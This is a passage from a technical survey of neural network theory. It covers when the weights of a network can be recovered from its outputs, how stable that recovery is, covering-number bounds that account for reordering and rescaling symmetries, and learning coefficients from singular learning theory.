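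For networks with tanh or other analytic activations, Sarangi and colleagues prove that the outputs at almost every choice of 2S + 1 inputs determine the whole function, and the same inputs work for all parameters at once. The proof uses a general theorem by Amir and colleagues and counts dimensions. Pairs of parameters (θ, η) form a space of dimension 2S. Some pairs give different functions that agree on every input chosen so far. Two different analytic functions can agree only on a set of inputs of measure zero, so each new generic input lowers the dimension of this set of pairs by at least one. After 2S inputs at most isolated pairs remain, and one more input removes them. The argument fails for ReLU because two ReLU networks that compute different functions can agree on a region of positive volume.

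*Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) combines this count with the uniqueness theorem of Vlačić and Bölcskei. For regular tanh networks of any depth, almost every choice of 2S + 1 inputs determines the weights, up to reordering and sign flips, among all regular networks of the same architecture. For the tanh version of the nine-parameter network, that is 19 inputs.

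Xia and Xu had earlier constructed an explicit list of points that works for all minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer, but its length grows exponentially with the width. For two inputs, the list has 464 points with two neurons and about 819 million with ten, where 2S + 1 is only 83. An explicit list is still useful because the generic result shows that a random choice of points works with probability one, but can't confirm that any particular choice works.

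We need far fewer inputs if we can also observe the hidden activations. If a is the activation vector of one layer and a′ that of the next, then $\tanh^{-1}(a') = Wa + b$, which is a system of linear equations for the weights W and biases b. Sarangi and colleagues show that one more input than the largest layer width is generically enough. A tanh version of the digit classifier would need 785 inputs instead of 179,221.

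### When small errors hide the weights

All these counts assume exact outputs. A rank is a whole number and cannot show how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. Suppose we replace (−2, 2) in the table with (−1.001, 2). The eight inputs still give rank 7, but the path product from x₁ through the first neuron now has to come from the difference between two almost equal outputs:

$$\frac{f(-1,\,2) - f(-1.001,\,2)}{0.001} = \frac{11 - 10.995}{0.001} = 5.$$

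An error of 0.001 in one of these outputs changes the result from 5 to 4 or 6.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues therefore distinguish identifiability from *inverse stability*, which requires that networks with similar outputs have similar weights, up to the standard symmetries. Going from weights to functions is unproblematic. As *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (2019) notes, networks with similar weights always compute similar functions on a bounded set of inputs. The reverse can fail even if we know the whole function. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that there are functions that come arbitrarily close to zero everywhere, although the weights needed to compute them grow without bound. A narrow spike has this property:

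$$n\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2n\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) + n\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac{2}{n^2}\right).$$

A network can compute a spike that is only 1/n high but has sides of slope n. A network of fixed size with bounded weights can produce only bounded slopes, so some weight must grow with n. Yet as n grows, the spike approaches the zero function, which a network computes when all its weights are zero.

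Tanh networks allow a better guarantee if we exclude weights that are very large or almost irregular. Grohs and Trödler show that the derivative of the realization map has full rank S at every regular parameter and nowhere else, and they use this to derive a stability bound. For any compact set of regular parameters and almost every choice of 2S + 1 inputs, there is a constant δ > 0 such that the outputs of any two networks with parameters in the set differ throughout a bounded input region by at most 1/δ times their largest difference at the sampled inputs. If each measured output is within ε of the true output, and we find a network in the same set that fits the measurements to within η, its error throughout the region is at most (ε + η)/δ.

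The proof does not establish how large δ is, and an extremely small δ would make the bound useless. Another result by Grohs and Trödler, on tanh networks with rounded outputs, suggests that this is a real concern. For these networks, the worst-case root-mean-square error of any reconstruction method falls no faster than 1/√n with n samples, until n reaches a threshold that can grow exponentially with depth. With exact outputs, 2S + 1 samples would eliminate the error.

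### Recovering weights from chosen queries

Some algorithms come with a proof that they find the weights, provided they can choose the inputs. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, consider networks with D inputs and m hidden neurons,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m g(w_j\cdot x + \tau_j),$$

where the activation g is smooth and the weight vectors have length one. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

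$$\nabla^2 f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m g''(w_j\cdot x + \tau_j)\, w_j w_j^\top.$$

Every Hessian is a combination of the same m rank-one matrices, with coefficients that depend on x. Hessians at different inputs can therefore be used as the second output was in the polynomial network with squares.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate Hessians at many random inputs from small differences between outputs, and find the space of matrices that they span.
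2. Search for unit vectors u such that uuᵀ lies in that space or very close to it. These are the weight vectors, up to sign.
3. Use derivatives along these vectors to find the signs and rough values for the biases, then refine the biases by gradient descent.

With high probability, this algorithm recovers all weights and biases to any desired accuracy from about D·m²·log²m queries, where D is the number of inputs and m the number of neurons, as long as m·log²m is at most of order D². The theorem assumes that the weight vectors are random, that the algorithm is given m and the activation function g, that the Hessians vary enough to reveal every neuron, and that the biases are small (at most about 0.6 in size for tanh). With 1,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons, there are about two million weights and biases, and D·m²·log²m is about 230 billion, not counting a constant factor. An algorithm with a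 proven guarantee can therefore use far more queries than identifiability requires.

The query outputs must also be very precise, because a second difference divides their errors by the square of the step size. If each output has an error of up to 0.000001 and the step is 0.01, the estimated second derivative can be wrong by 0.04.

In a deep network, the Hessian mixes the weights of different layers. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with smooth activations and layers that get narrower towards the output. Near a fixed input, the Hessians of such a network are approximately linear combinations of rank-one matrices built from *entangled weights*. For the first layer, these are the ordinary weight vectors. For the second, they are the columns of W₁GW₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the first two layers and G is the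 diagonal matrix of the slopes of the first-layer activations at that input.

Fiedler and colleagues prove that about D²·m queries, all chosen in advance, are enough to recover the entangled weights stably, where m is now the total number of neurons. They used heuristics to assign each vector to its layer and find the remaining scales and biases. These worked in their experiments, but the proof does not cover them.

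Neither method works for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm follows the folds instead, but Xia and Xu point out that it doesn't give an explicit number of samples for exact recovery. Methods that recover weights from queries can also be used to copy a model deliberately, which is one reason to know when a sample is sufficient.

### Learning from random data

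Most training data come from a fixed distribution, so we can't choose two inputs on opposite sides of a fold or two inputs 0.01 apart. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) analyses how much an ideal learner can infer from such data. A teacher network with one hidden layer generates the outputs, and a student network of the same kind is fitted to them. The width is proportional to the input dimension, and the sample size is proportional to the number of weights.

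If data are scarce, the student can recover only two combinations of the teacher's weights. With incoming weight vectors $w_i$ and outgoing weights $v_i$, they are, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_i v_i w_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i v_i\, w_i w_i^\top.$$

These do not determine the individual neurons, for the same reason a sum of squares does not determine which expressions were squared. The student's neurons begin to align with the teacher's only above a threshold, a transition the paper calls specialisation.

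A learner can predict well without reaching this point. According to *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), if the activation is purely quadratic and the outputs contain no noise, a student with Gaussian weights can learn the second combination exactly and predict perfectly without knowing the weights. For other activations, the error drops suddenly at the specialisation threshold, but in simulations, algorithms can have trouble finding the specialised solution even when it is by far the most probable given the data.

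### When computation is the obstacle

For some networks, this difficulty doesn't depend on the algorithm. But for networks with one hidden layer, there are good algorithms when the data is random. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) lets an adversary choose the weights, then adds a small random perturbation to every incoming weight. If the inputs are Gaussian, its algorithm learns the perturbed network in polynomial time. The network can have more neurons than input coordinates, for instance 4,999 neurons with 100 coordinates. The perturbation destroys special arrangements, such as almost parallel weight vectors, that would make the neurons hard to separate.

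Deeper networks may remain hard to learn even after a perturbation. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) proves, under a standard type of hardness assumption, that no efficient algorithm learns all perturbed ReLU networks of depth 3 from Gaussian inputs. Depth here counts the output layer, which also applies a ReLU; without that ReLU, the result holds from depth 4. For some other input distributions, even perturbed networks with one hidden layer may be hard to learn.

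*Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) describes the depth-3 result as covering *improper* learning, where the algorithm may return any function that predicts well, not just a network of the same form. Recovering the weights would also give a good predictor, so efficient recovery is impossible too. More data would not help, because the obstacle is computing time.

The perturbed networks have full-rank weight matrices, but the theorem does not establish that they are identifiable, and generic ReLU weights need not be. A one-hidden-layer tanh network with random weights is a cleaner example, because it is identifiable with probability one by Sussmann's theorem. Yet Fornasier and colleagues cite evidence that finding the weights is hard on average when the number of neurons lies between D^{3/2} and D². Their own search is guaranteed to converge in this range, but possibly to a vector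 that is not one of the weights. They attribute the difficulty to telling true solutions from false ones. In their experiments, the method remained surprisingly successful up to about D²/2 neurons. Beyond that number, the matrices $w_j w_j^\top$ span all symmetric matrices, so the Hessians no longer distinguish the true weights from other vectors.

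## Whether removing symmetries lowers the samples needed to predict

The number of samples needed for prediction depends on how many different functions the network can compute, which the number of parameters overstates. One might hope that counting equivalent parameter settings only once would give a much lower estimate of the samples needed, and perhaps explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples can predict well.

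Suppose the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. A network's *risk* is its expected loss on a new example, and its *excess risk* is its risk minus the lowest risk any network of the same architecture can reach. The *sample complexity* of prediction is the number of training examples needed to keep the learned network's excess risk below a chosen target with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from.

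### From counting functions to counting samples

Suppose first that we choose among m fixed functions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss of any one function on n random examples differs from its risk by more than t with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. The probability that this happens for at least one of the m functions is at most m times as large. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

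$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

Every average is then within t of the corresponding risk, so the function with the lowest average loss has an excess risk of at most 2t. With a million functions and t = δ = 0.05, we need 3,501 examples. With a trillion functions we need 6,264, which is less than twice as many.

A network can compute infinitely many functions, but many of them are almost the same. The *covering number* $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every function the network can compute lies within ε of one of them at every input. We can apply the argument above to these functions. If the loss never changes by more than the prediction does, this approximation adds only a few multiples of ε to the excess risk. The number of examples we need therefore grows with $\ln \mathcal N(\varepsilon)$. To keep the covering number finite, we have to limit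 the size of the inputs and weights, so from here on every weight and bias lies between −B and B.

### Rounding the weights

The usual way to bound a covering number is to round every parameter to a grid and count the grid points. Take the nine-parameter ReLU network with B = 5 and inputs between −1 and 1. Each hidden activation is then at most 15. If we change every parameter by at most h, each activation changes by at most 3h, and the output changes by at most

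$$2\,(15h + 5\cdot 3h) + h = 61h.$$

For ε = 0.1, we can therefore round each parameter by up to 0.1/61 ≈ 0.0016, so 3,050 grid values cover the range from −5 to 5. With nine parameters, the grid has 3,050⁹ ≈ 2.3 × 10³¹ points. In general, this method gives a bound of the form $(c/\varepsilon)^S$, where c depends on the architecture, the inputs and B.

Deeper networks need finer grids because each layer can amplify the rounding errors of the layers before it. In *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, Ou and Bölcskei (2024) consider inputs between 0 and 1 and a network with L layers of weights and no layer wider than W. They show that a rounding error of h changes the output by at most $L(W+1)^L B^{L-1}h$. With W = 128, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound requires 22 binary digits after the point for two layers of weights and 81 for ten.

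### Dividing by the number of orderings

Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, improved this bound by using the fact that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer leaves the network's function unchanged. Every network can be reordered so that the biases in each hidden layer decrease from first to last, so it is enough to cover networks of this kind. They fill only a fraction 1/G of the parameter space, and Shen concludes that the covering number is at most $(c/\varepsilon)^S/G$. This holds for any continuous activation that does not change too abruptly, because the reordering symmetry does not depend on the activation.

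However, a region with 1/G of the volume can need more than 1/G of the grid points. Suppose the biases of 128 neurons can each take ten values. Dividing the 10¹²⁸ possible lists by 128! gives a number far below one, although there are about 36 trillion sorted lists. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping the grid points that are reorderings of one another, keeping one point from each group, and counting those points directly. Most groups have G members, but those that contain identical neurons have fewer, so the number of groups is somewhat larger than the number of grid points divided by G. Burnside's lemma, a standard formula for counting such groups, shows that a larger constant c is enough to cover the extra groups.

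### Lowering the exponent by rescaling

Deng and colleagues then use the fact that a ReLU neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's function. We can scale up a neuron's incoming weights and bias until the largest reaches the limit B in absolute value, then divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, which keeps them within the limit. In a deep network, we do this one layer at a time, starting from the first.

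In the nine-parameter network, the first neuron's incoming parameters (1, 2, −1) become (2.5, 5, −2.5), and its outgoing weight falls from 5 to 2. One of each neuron's three incoming parameters is now exactly 5 or −5, so it no longer needs a grid. It can be any of the three and have either sign, so each neuron has about 6 · 3,050² possible sets of incoming parameters instead of 3,050³.

| Symmetries used | Functions in the cover | Natural logarithm |
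|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 × 10³¹ | 72.2 |
| Reordering | 1.1 × 10³¹ | 71.5 |
| Rescaling | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 59.7 |
| Both | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 59.1 |

Using both symmetries makes the list about half a million times shorter. With δ = 0.05, this reduces the number of examples in the formula above by about 17%.

The shorter list covers the same functions. A learner who picks the function with the lowest training loss therefore picks from the same set and needs as many examples as before. The symmetries show that the first estimate was too pessimistic, but removing them does not make the network easier to learn.

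For a network with H hidden neurons, the same argument removes one grid coordinate per neuron. Deng and colleagues obtain

$$\mathcal N(\varepsilon) \le \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\right)^{S-H}.$$

The theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks, in which H counts the channels that can be rescaled independently. A convolutional channel uses the same weights at every position in an image, so it has one free scale however large the image is. In a residual block, only the inner channels have free scales, because the skip connection ties the scales of the output to those of the input.

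Activations with a fixed scale do not allow this reduction. ReLU6, for example, clips its output at 6, and rescaling a neuron would change the distance between its bends at 0 and 6. For such activations, Deng and colleagues prove an upper bound with exponent S. They also prove a lower bound with exponent (S − H)/7 when layers have at least four neurons and B is large enough. The true exponent could lie anywhere between the two.

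### Whether the bound can be improved

Deng and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with at least two neurons in every hidden layer, the exponent S − H cannot be lowered. They find a parameter with functional dimension S − H and place a grid in a small cube around it. They space the grid so that the functions at any two grid points differ by at least 3ε at some input. No function is within ε of both, so a cover needs at least as many functions as the grid has points, and that number grows like $\varepsilon^{-(S-H)}$.

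This result is consistent with the hidden symmetries of deep ReLU networks, which give many random networks a functional dimension below S − H. A cover has to include every function the architecture can compute, and as ε shrinks, the parameters with full functional dimension account for almost all of the cover, even if they are rare. The covering number is therefore a worst-case measure, and the effective dimension near a particular true function can be much lower.

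The cube contains only one copy of each network, so it cannot be used to check the factor 1/G. To check it, Deng and colleagues measure the (S − H)-dimensional volume of the whole set of functions. If almost every function comes from exactly G reordered copies, this volume is the sum of the contributions of all normalized parameters, divided by G. They prove a lower bound with the factor 1/G for networks with one hidden layer. The bound also holds for deeper networks if their architecture is generically identifiable, which is still an open question.

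The open question matters less for prediction than for recovering weights. If almost every function of full dimension has up to k inequivalent parameter settings instead of one, the lower bound falls by a factor of at most k. Even with k = 1,000, its natural logarithm falls by at most 6.9.

Ou and Bölcskei had already proved, without using symmetries, that for widths and depths of at least 60 the logarithm of the covering number lies between two constant multiples of

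$$W^2 L\,\ln\frac{(W+1)^L B^L}{\varepsilon}.$$

In such networks, symmetries can affect only the constant. Ou and Bölcskei used the same bounds to remove a factor of log⁶(n) from the best known rate for learning Lipschitz functions (functions whose slope stays below a fixed limit). Better covering arguments can therefore improve sample bounds considerably, even without accounting for symmetries.

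### Why an enormous factor saves so little

In a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, accounting for reorderings of the neurons divides the bound by 128!, or about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵. At ε = 0.01, lowering the exponent by 128 also multiplies the bound by 0.01¹²⁸ = 10⁻²⁵⁶.

If the network has 784 inputs and one output, these two factors lower the number of samples needed by about 0.2%. The network then has S = 100,609 parameters, and $\varepsilon^{-S}$ is 10²⁰¹²¹⁸. Together the factors remove about 472 of this number's more than 200,000 digits, and the number of samples depends on its logarithm, which is proportional to the number of digits.

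With a single input, the same hidden layer has only 385 parameters and the saving is large. The table gives natural logarithms at ε = 0.01 and omits the constant c. Its last row describes one hidden layer inside a deep network of constant width.

| | Parameters | ln of ε^(−S) | Saved by rescaling | Saved by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons, 1 input | 385 | 1,773 | 589 | 496 |
| 128 neurons, 784 inputs | 100,609 | 463,322 | 589 | 496 |
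| 1,024 neurons, 1,024 inputs from the layer before | 1,049,600 | 4,833,587 | 4,716 | 6,078 |

Each hidden neuron has one free scale, regardless of how many incoming weights it has. In a deep network of constant width W, each neuron has W weights and a bias, so rescaling lowers the exponent by a fraction of about 1/(W + 1), or about 0.1% at width 1,024. Reordering neurons gives a similar reduction at that width, because ln(W!) is roughly W ln W while the number of parameters per layer grows like W².

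Convolutional layers follow the same rule. A 3×3 filter with one input channel has nine weights and a bias, so rescaling removes about a tenth of the layer's parameters from the exponent. With 256 input channels, each filter has 2,305 parameters, and rescaling removes only 0.04% of them.

### Bounds on the prediction error

Deng and colleagues use their covering bound to limit the excess risk of the network with the lowest training loss. For a general loss, the excess risk is at most of order $\sqrt{(S-H)/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. For squared loss, the bound falls faster, like $(S-H)/n$. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many examples for a general loss and about twice as many for squared loss.

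For regression there is also a lower bound. Suppose the outputs come from a network in the class plus normal noise with variance v. For large n, no method can guarantee an expected squared error below about

$$\frac{v\,(S-H)}{n}$$

for every network in the class. For the nine-parameter network with v = 0.25 and 1,000 examples, this is 0.25 · 7/1,000 = 0.00175. Replacing S − H with the raw parameter count would give 0.00225, which overstates the difficulty.

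If the true function is in the class, choosing the network with the smallest squared error comes close to this limit. The upper bound for this method also grows in proportion to S − H, but with an extra factor of ln n and a constant of at least 72. The bound confirms that S − H is the right measure of dimension for the worst case, but it is too loose to predict the error of an actual network.

The covering number is based on the distance between functions over all inputs, so the same cover works for every input distribution. Deng and colleagues use this to extend their bound for general losses to adversarial training, where the loss at an example is the largest loss within a small distance of it. A cover based only on the training inputs would not be enough for this extension, since two functions can agree at those inputs and differ nearby.

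Rescaling also helps with networks that need some very large weights. The bound gets worse as B grows, but in a deep network we can spread a large factor over many layers. For example, a factor of a million becomes a factor of about 2 in each of 20 layers. Deng and colleagues combine this with known approximation results to derive nearly optimal learning rates for smooth functions, while keeping the limit on the weights independent of n. Those rates were already known for networks with other restrictions.

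### Overparameterized networks

Suppose we train the network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons on 60,000 images. If we use the logarithms in the table as ln m in the first formula, the guaranteed maximum gap t between training loss and risk is 1.965 when we ignore symmetries and 1.963 when we account for them. The loss cannot exceed 1, so neither guarantee rules anything out. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls such bounds vacuous and says they are the usual result when parameters far outnumber examples. To lower t to 0.1, we would need about 23.17 million images when ignoring symmetries and 23.11 million when accounting for them. Including the constant c would make both image counts more than four times as large, even with weights and inputs limited to 1. Shen acknowledges that the improved bounds can still be vacuous for extremely overparameterized networks.

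Better constants would not solve the problem. Suppose we train the same architecture twice on the same images, once with correct labels and once with random ones, using a network large enough to fit both. S, H, G and the covering number are the same both times, but only the first network can predict new labels better than chance. To explain the difference, we have to look at the data and at which function training finds.

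Bounds based on the size of the trained weights do distinguish between the two networks. But according to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), these bounds are also vacuous in the overparameterized regime and can be anti-correlated with how well networks generalize.

Zhao and colleagues attribute a significant portion of the redundancy in overparameterized models to symmetries. Reordering and rescaling can hardly account for this in wide ReLU networks, since together they reduce the estimate by only about 0.2% in the examples above. Attention layers with few heads have much larger exact symmetries, but Deng and colleagues leave attention to future work. Deng and colleagues also suggest counting data-dependent symmetries, which could reduce the estimate much further when parameters outnumber examples.

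The standard symmetries do not favour functions that generalize, either. Shen argues that they make training easier because having G copies of a solution multiplies the chance that a random starting point is close to one. But a solution that has memorized noise has as many copies, as long as all its neurons are different.

Functions that need fewer neurons than the network has are an exception, because the spare neurons give them larger fibers. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) suggests that this may link symmetry to generalization. Fitting noisy data exactly typically takes many more neurons than computing a simple underlying function, so in a wide network, the solutions that compute the simple function would occupy more of the parameter space than those that fit the noise.

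This could also explain why researchers often associate good generalization with wide minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. Width alone cannot cause good generalization, because rescaling a neuron changes the width without changing the function. In the nine-parameter network, the second derivative of the squared error at the input (2, 1) with respect to the first outgoing weight is 2 · 3² = 18, and rescaling the neuron by 5 raises it to 2 · 15² = 450. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* therefore proposes that wide minima tend to represent simpler functions, which generalize because they are simple. It offers no proof, and it treats training's tendency to reach such minima as a fortunate coincidence.

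## What non-unique parameters do to estimation and generalization

A covering number depends on how many functions a network can compute, but not on how many parameter settings produce each one. This redundancy matters when we estimate the parameters, average over them, or pick them at random. It makes the usual error bars on weights meaningless, but it can also make predictions more accurate.

### Error bars and the information matrix

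With normal noise of variance v, maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the parameters with the smallest squared error on the data. The Fisher information matrix of a network is then

$$I(\theta) = \frac1v\,\mathbb E_x\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)^\top\big].$$

If only one θ fits the true distribution and I(θ) is invertible, the estimate from n examples is approximately normal around θ, with covariance I(θ)⁻¹/n. The square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors that statistical software prints next to each coefficient.

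Take the model y = a·tanh(bx) + noise, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the true values are a = b = 1, the theory works. The only other solution is (−1, −1), which we can exclude by requiring a > 0. But if the true function is zero, every point with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly, so the solutions form a cross in the plane. The derivatives of the model are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = \tanh(bx), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = \frac{a\,x}{\cosh^2(bx)}.$$

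The second of these two derivatives is zero for every input on the line a = 0, and the first is zero for every input on the line b = 0. The information matrix is therefore singular on both lines, and all its entries are zero where they cross. A singular matrix has no inverse, so the formula for the standard errors, which requires the inverse, can't be used there.

Estimation is already difficult near the cross. Even if we know a and only estimate b, the standard error of b is proportional to 1/(|a|√n), so lowering a from 1 to 0.01 makes it 100 times larger. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, plot the posterior distribution of a and b for a two-parameter tanh model like this one. The posterior is far from normal even with 5,000 examples and nonzero true values for both parameters.

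### When the matrix is invertible

In *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu proves that the information matrix of a network with one hidden layer is invertible exactly when Sussmann's three conditions hold, meaning that the network has no redundant neuron. The proof covers the logistic activation, which is a shifted and rescaled tanh, and inputs whose density is continuous and positive everywhere. Like the proof of uniqueness, it uses the poles of the activation, here to show that no nontrivial weighted sum of the derivatives is zero for every input.

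Grohs and Trödler's theorem on the rank of the derivative extends this to deep tanh networks. In ReLU networks, we have to fix the free scales first, as noted in the first section.

Fukumizu needed the matrix's inverse for a method that chooses the most informative training inputs. To keep the matrix invertible, the procedure removes a neuron during training, or merges it with another, if this changes the function by less than a threshold proportional to 1/n in mean square. These changes do not increase the average error.

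Without such a step, spare neurons let maximum likelihood fit noise. The *log-likelihood ratio* measures how much better the best-fitting network explains the data than the true function does. In a regular model with d parameters, it averages about d/2 regardless of the number of examples, n. Fukumizu's *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* shows that with one spare neuron the ratio eventually exceeds any fixed bound as n grows, and that with two or more it can grow at least as fast as a multiple of ln n.

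Two steep tanh neurons can form a narrow bump that fits the noise in one small interval of inputs. With m separate intervals, the network can place the bump wherever the noise looks most like a signal. The largest of m independent standard normal variables is about √(2 ln m), and the gain in log-likelihood is half its square, or about ln m. In Fukumizu's proof, m grows like a small power of n.

Neurons can be arbitrarily steep only if their weights can be arbitrarily large, so bounding the weights keeps the ratio bounded. *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (Rynkiewicz, 2008) uses this to show that criteria such as BIC select the true number of hidden neurons as n grows. BIC penalizes a model with d parameters by (d/2)·ln n. The usual derivation of BIC requires an invertible information matrix, but this result holds without one. We can therefore estimate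 from data how many neurons a function needs, even though the weights of a spare neuron remain undetermined.

### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* replaces the information matrix with a measure of volume, which is the fraction of parameters drawn from a prior distribution that have an error below ε. For a model with two regular parameters and squared error a² + b², these parameters form a small disc. For a·tanh(bx) with true function zero, the error is a²b² up to a constant factor, and they form a thickened cross. The table assumes that a and b are uniform between −1 and 1 and ignores the constant.

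| Largest error allowed | Regular model | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

In the regular model the fraction is proportional to ε. For the cross it is √ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), which shrinks much more slowly. In general, the fraction behaves like

$$\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m is its multiplicity. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, so λ = 1 when d = 2. The cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

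Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, reads λ and m from the poles of the integral of K(θ)^z over the prior, where K is the error measured as relative entropy. For the cross,

$$\int_{-1}^{1}\!\int_{-1}^{1} (a^2b^2)^z\,da\,db = \left(\frac{2}{2z+1}\right)^2,$$

which has a double pole at z = −1/2. This is easy because a²b² is a product of powers. For more complicated errors, a theorem of Hironaka guarantees that suitable changes of coordinates turn K into such a product locally.

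The coefficient determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Such a learner weights every parameter by how well it explains the data, then averages the predictions. After n examples, parameters with K well above 1/n have lost almost all their weight, which leaves a fraction of about $n^{-\lambda}$ of the prior (ignoring m). The learner has therefore given the data a probability about $n^{-\lambda}$ times the probability under the truth, which corresponds to an excess log-loss of λ ln n. The next example adds

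$$\lambda\ln(n+1) - \lambda\ln n \approx \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

For normal noise, this corresponds to an expected squared error of 2vλ/n, so 2λ acts as the effective number of parameters. With v = 0.25 and 1,000 examples, the Bayesian prediction has an error of 0.0005 for two regular parameters and 0.00025 for the cross, even though the posterior for the cross never concentrates on a single pair (a, b).

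### From scaling symmetry to further degeneracy

Now suppose that rescaling is the only continuous way to change a ReLU network without changing its function. The error then stays constant in H directions and grows quadratically in the other S − H, which gives λ = (S − H)/2. The Bayesian error 2vλ/n then equals v(S − H)/n, the worst-case lower bound from the previous section. (Watanabe's theorems assume an analytic error function, which ReLU networks need not have, so for them this is only a count of dimensions.)

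*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves the analogous formula for polynomial networks. Let d be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetry group. The coefficient is d/2 if the derivative has rank d at every real parameter in the allowed region that produces the true function. This applies to the earlier function with inequivalent sets of weights, ((x² + y²)², (x² − y²)²), whose coefficient is (12 − 4)/2 = 4, the same as for a typical function. The set of functions crosses itself there, but the parameters near each set of weights map to only one smooth sheet.

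A drop in rank lowers the coefficient λ. If the rank is r < d at a parameter in the interior of the region where all neurons are in use, then λ is at most (d + r)/4. Each of the r directions that change the function at first order contributes 1/2. In the other d − r directions, the error grows at most roughly as the fourth power of the distance, so each contributes at most 1/4.

Redundant neurons can lower the coefficient much further. The network $b\,(ax)^3$ has two weights and one free scale, so its coefficient is 1/2 for any nonzero true function. When the true function is zero, the error is proportional to $a^6b^2$ and the coefficient falls to 1/6.

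Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a general upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. For tanh with one input and one output, we can understand it from the power series

$$\sum_i a_i\tanh(b_i x) = \Big(\sum_i a_i b_i\Big)x - \frac13\Big(\sum_i a_i b_i^3\Big)x^3 + \dots$$

If all the neurons are spare, all of these sums must be zero. When the $b_i$ are small, the sums with high powers are tiny anyway, so they restrict the weights less. To calculate the bound on 2λ, Kurumadani assigns the sums the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, then adds these values in order until the total reaches the number of spare incoming weights. If the last value would exceed that number, only a fraction of that sum is counted. The bound is the number of sums counted, plus the number of parameters in the neurons that the true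 function needs.

With ten spare neurons, the budget of 10 covers the items that require 1, 3 and 5 units, plus one seventh of the item that requires 7. A network with ten hidden neurons and 20 weights then behaves as follows.

| Neurons the true function needs | Effective number of parameters, 2λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.14 |
| 1 | at most 5 |
| 5 | at most 12.2 |
| 10 | 20 |

The entry for zero neurons is exact, because for one input the bound agrees with the known value. With more inputs, the bound can be too high.

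These numbers do not conflict with the worst-case bounds from covering numbers, which must cover true functions that need all ten neurons. The coefficient applies to one true function, in the limit of many examples with a fixed network. A true function that is very close to zero but not equal to it will look like zero until n is large enough to reveal the difference, and the larger coefficient applies only after that point.

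### Redundancy as a bias toward simple functions

In Bayesian learning, the coefficient also helps determine which solution the posterior favours. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) compares two solutions that have about the same training loss but different *local* learning coefficients, λ_a and λ_b. A local coefficient measures the volume around one solution. The posterior favours the solution with the lower coefficient by a factor of roughly $n^{|\lambda_a-\lambda_b|}$, where n is the number of training examples. If the coefficients differ by 5 and there are 10,000 examples, the factor is about 10²⁰.

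This preference can reverse as data accumulate. Watanabe shows that the posterior concentrates where nL + λ ln n is smallest, with L the average loss. Suppose a complex solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ 5 higher. The posterior favors the simple solution until about 4,200 examples, when 0.01n overtakes 5 ln n, and then jumps to the complex solution in a different part of the parameter space.

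These results hold in the limit of large n. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound for finite samples, using a simple learner. The learner redraws all the weights of a wide network (the student) at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. The labels come from a narrower network of the same depth (the teacher), and every weight takes one of Q values, including zero.

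Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. The learner needs at most about 1/p attempts, so in effect it chooses from a list of about 1/p functions drawn before it saw the data. As with any finite list, the number of examples it needs depends on the logarithm of the list's length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's error rate is below ε if

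$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/p) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

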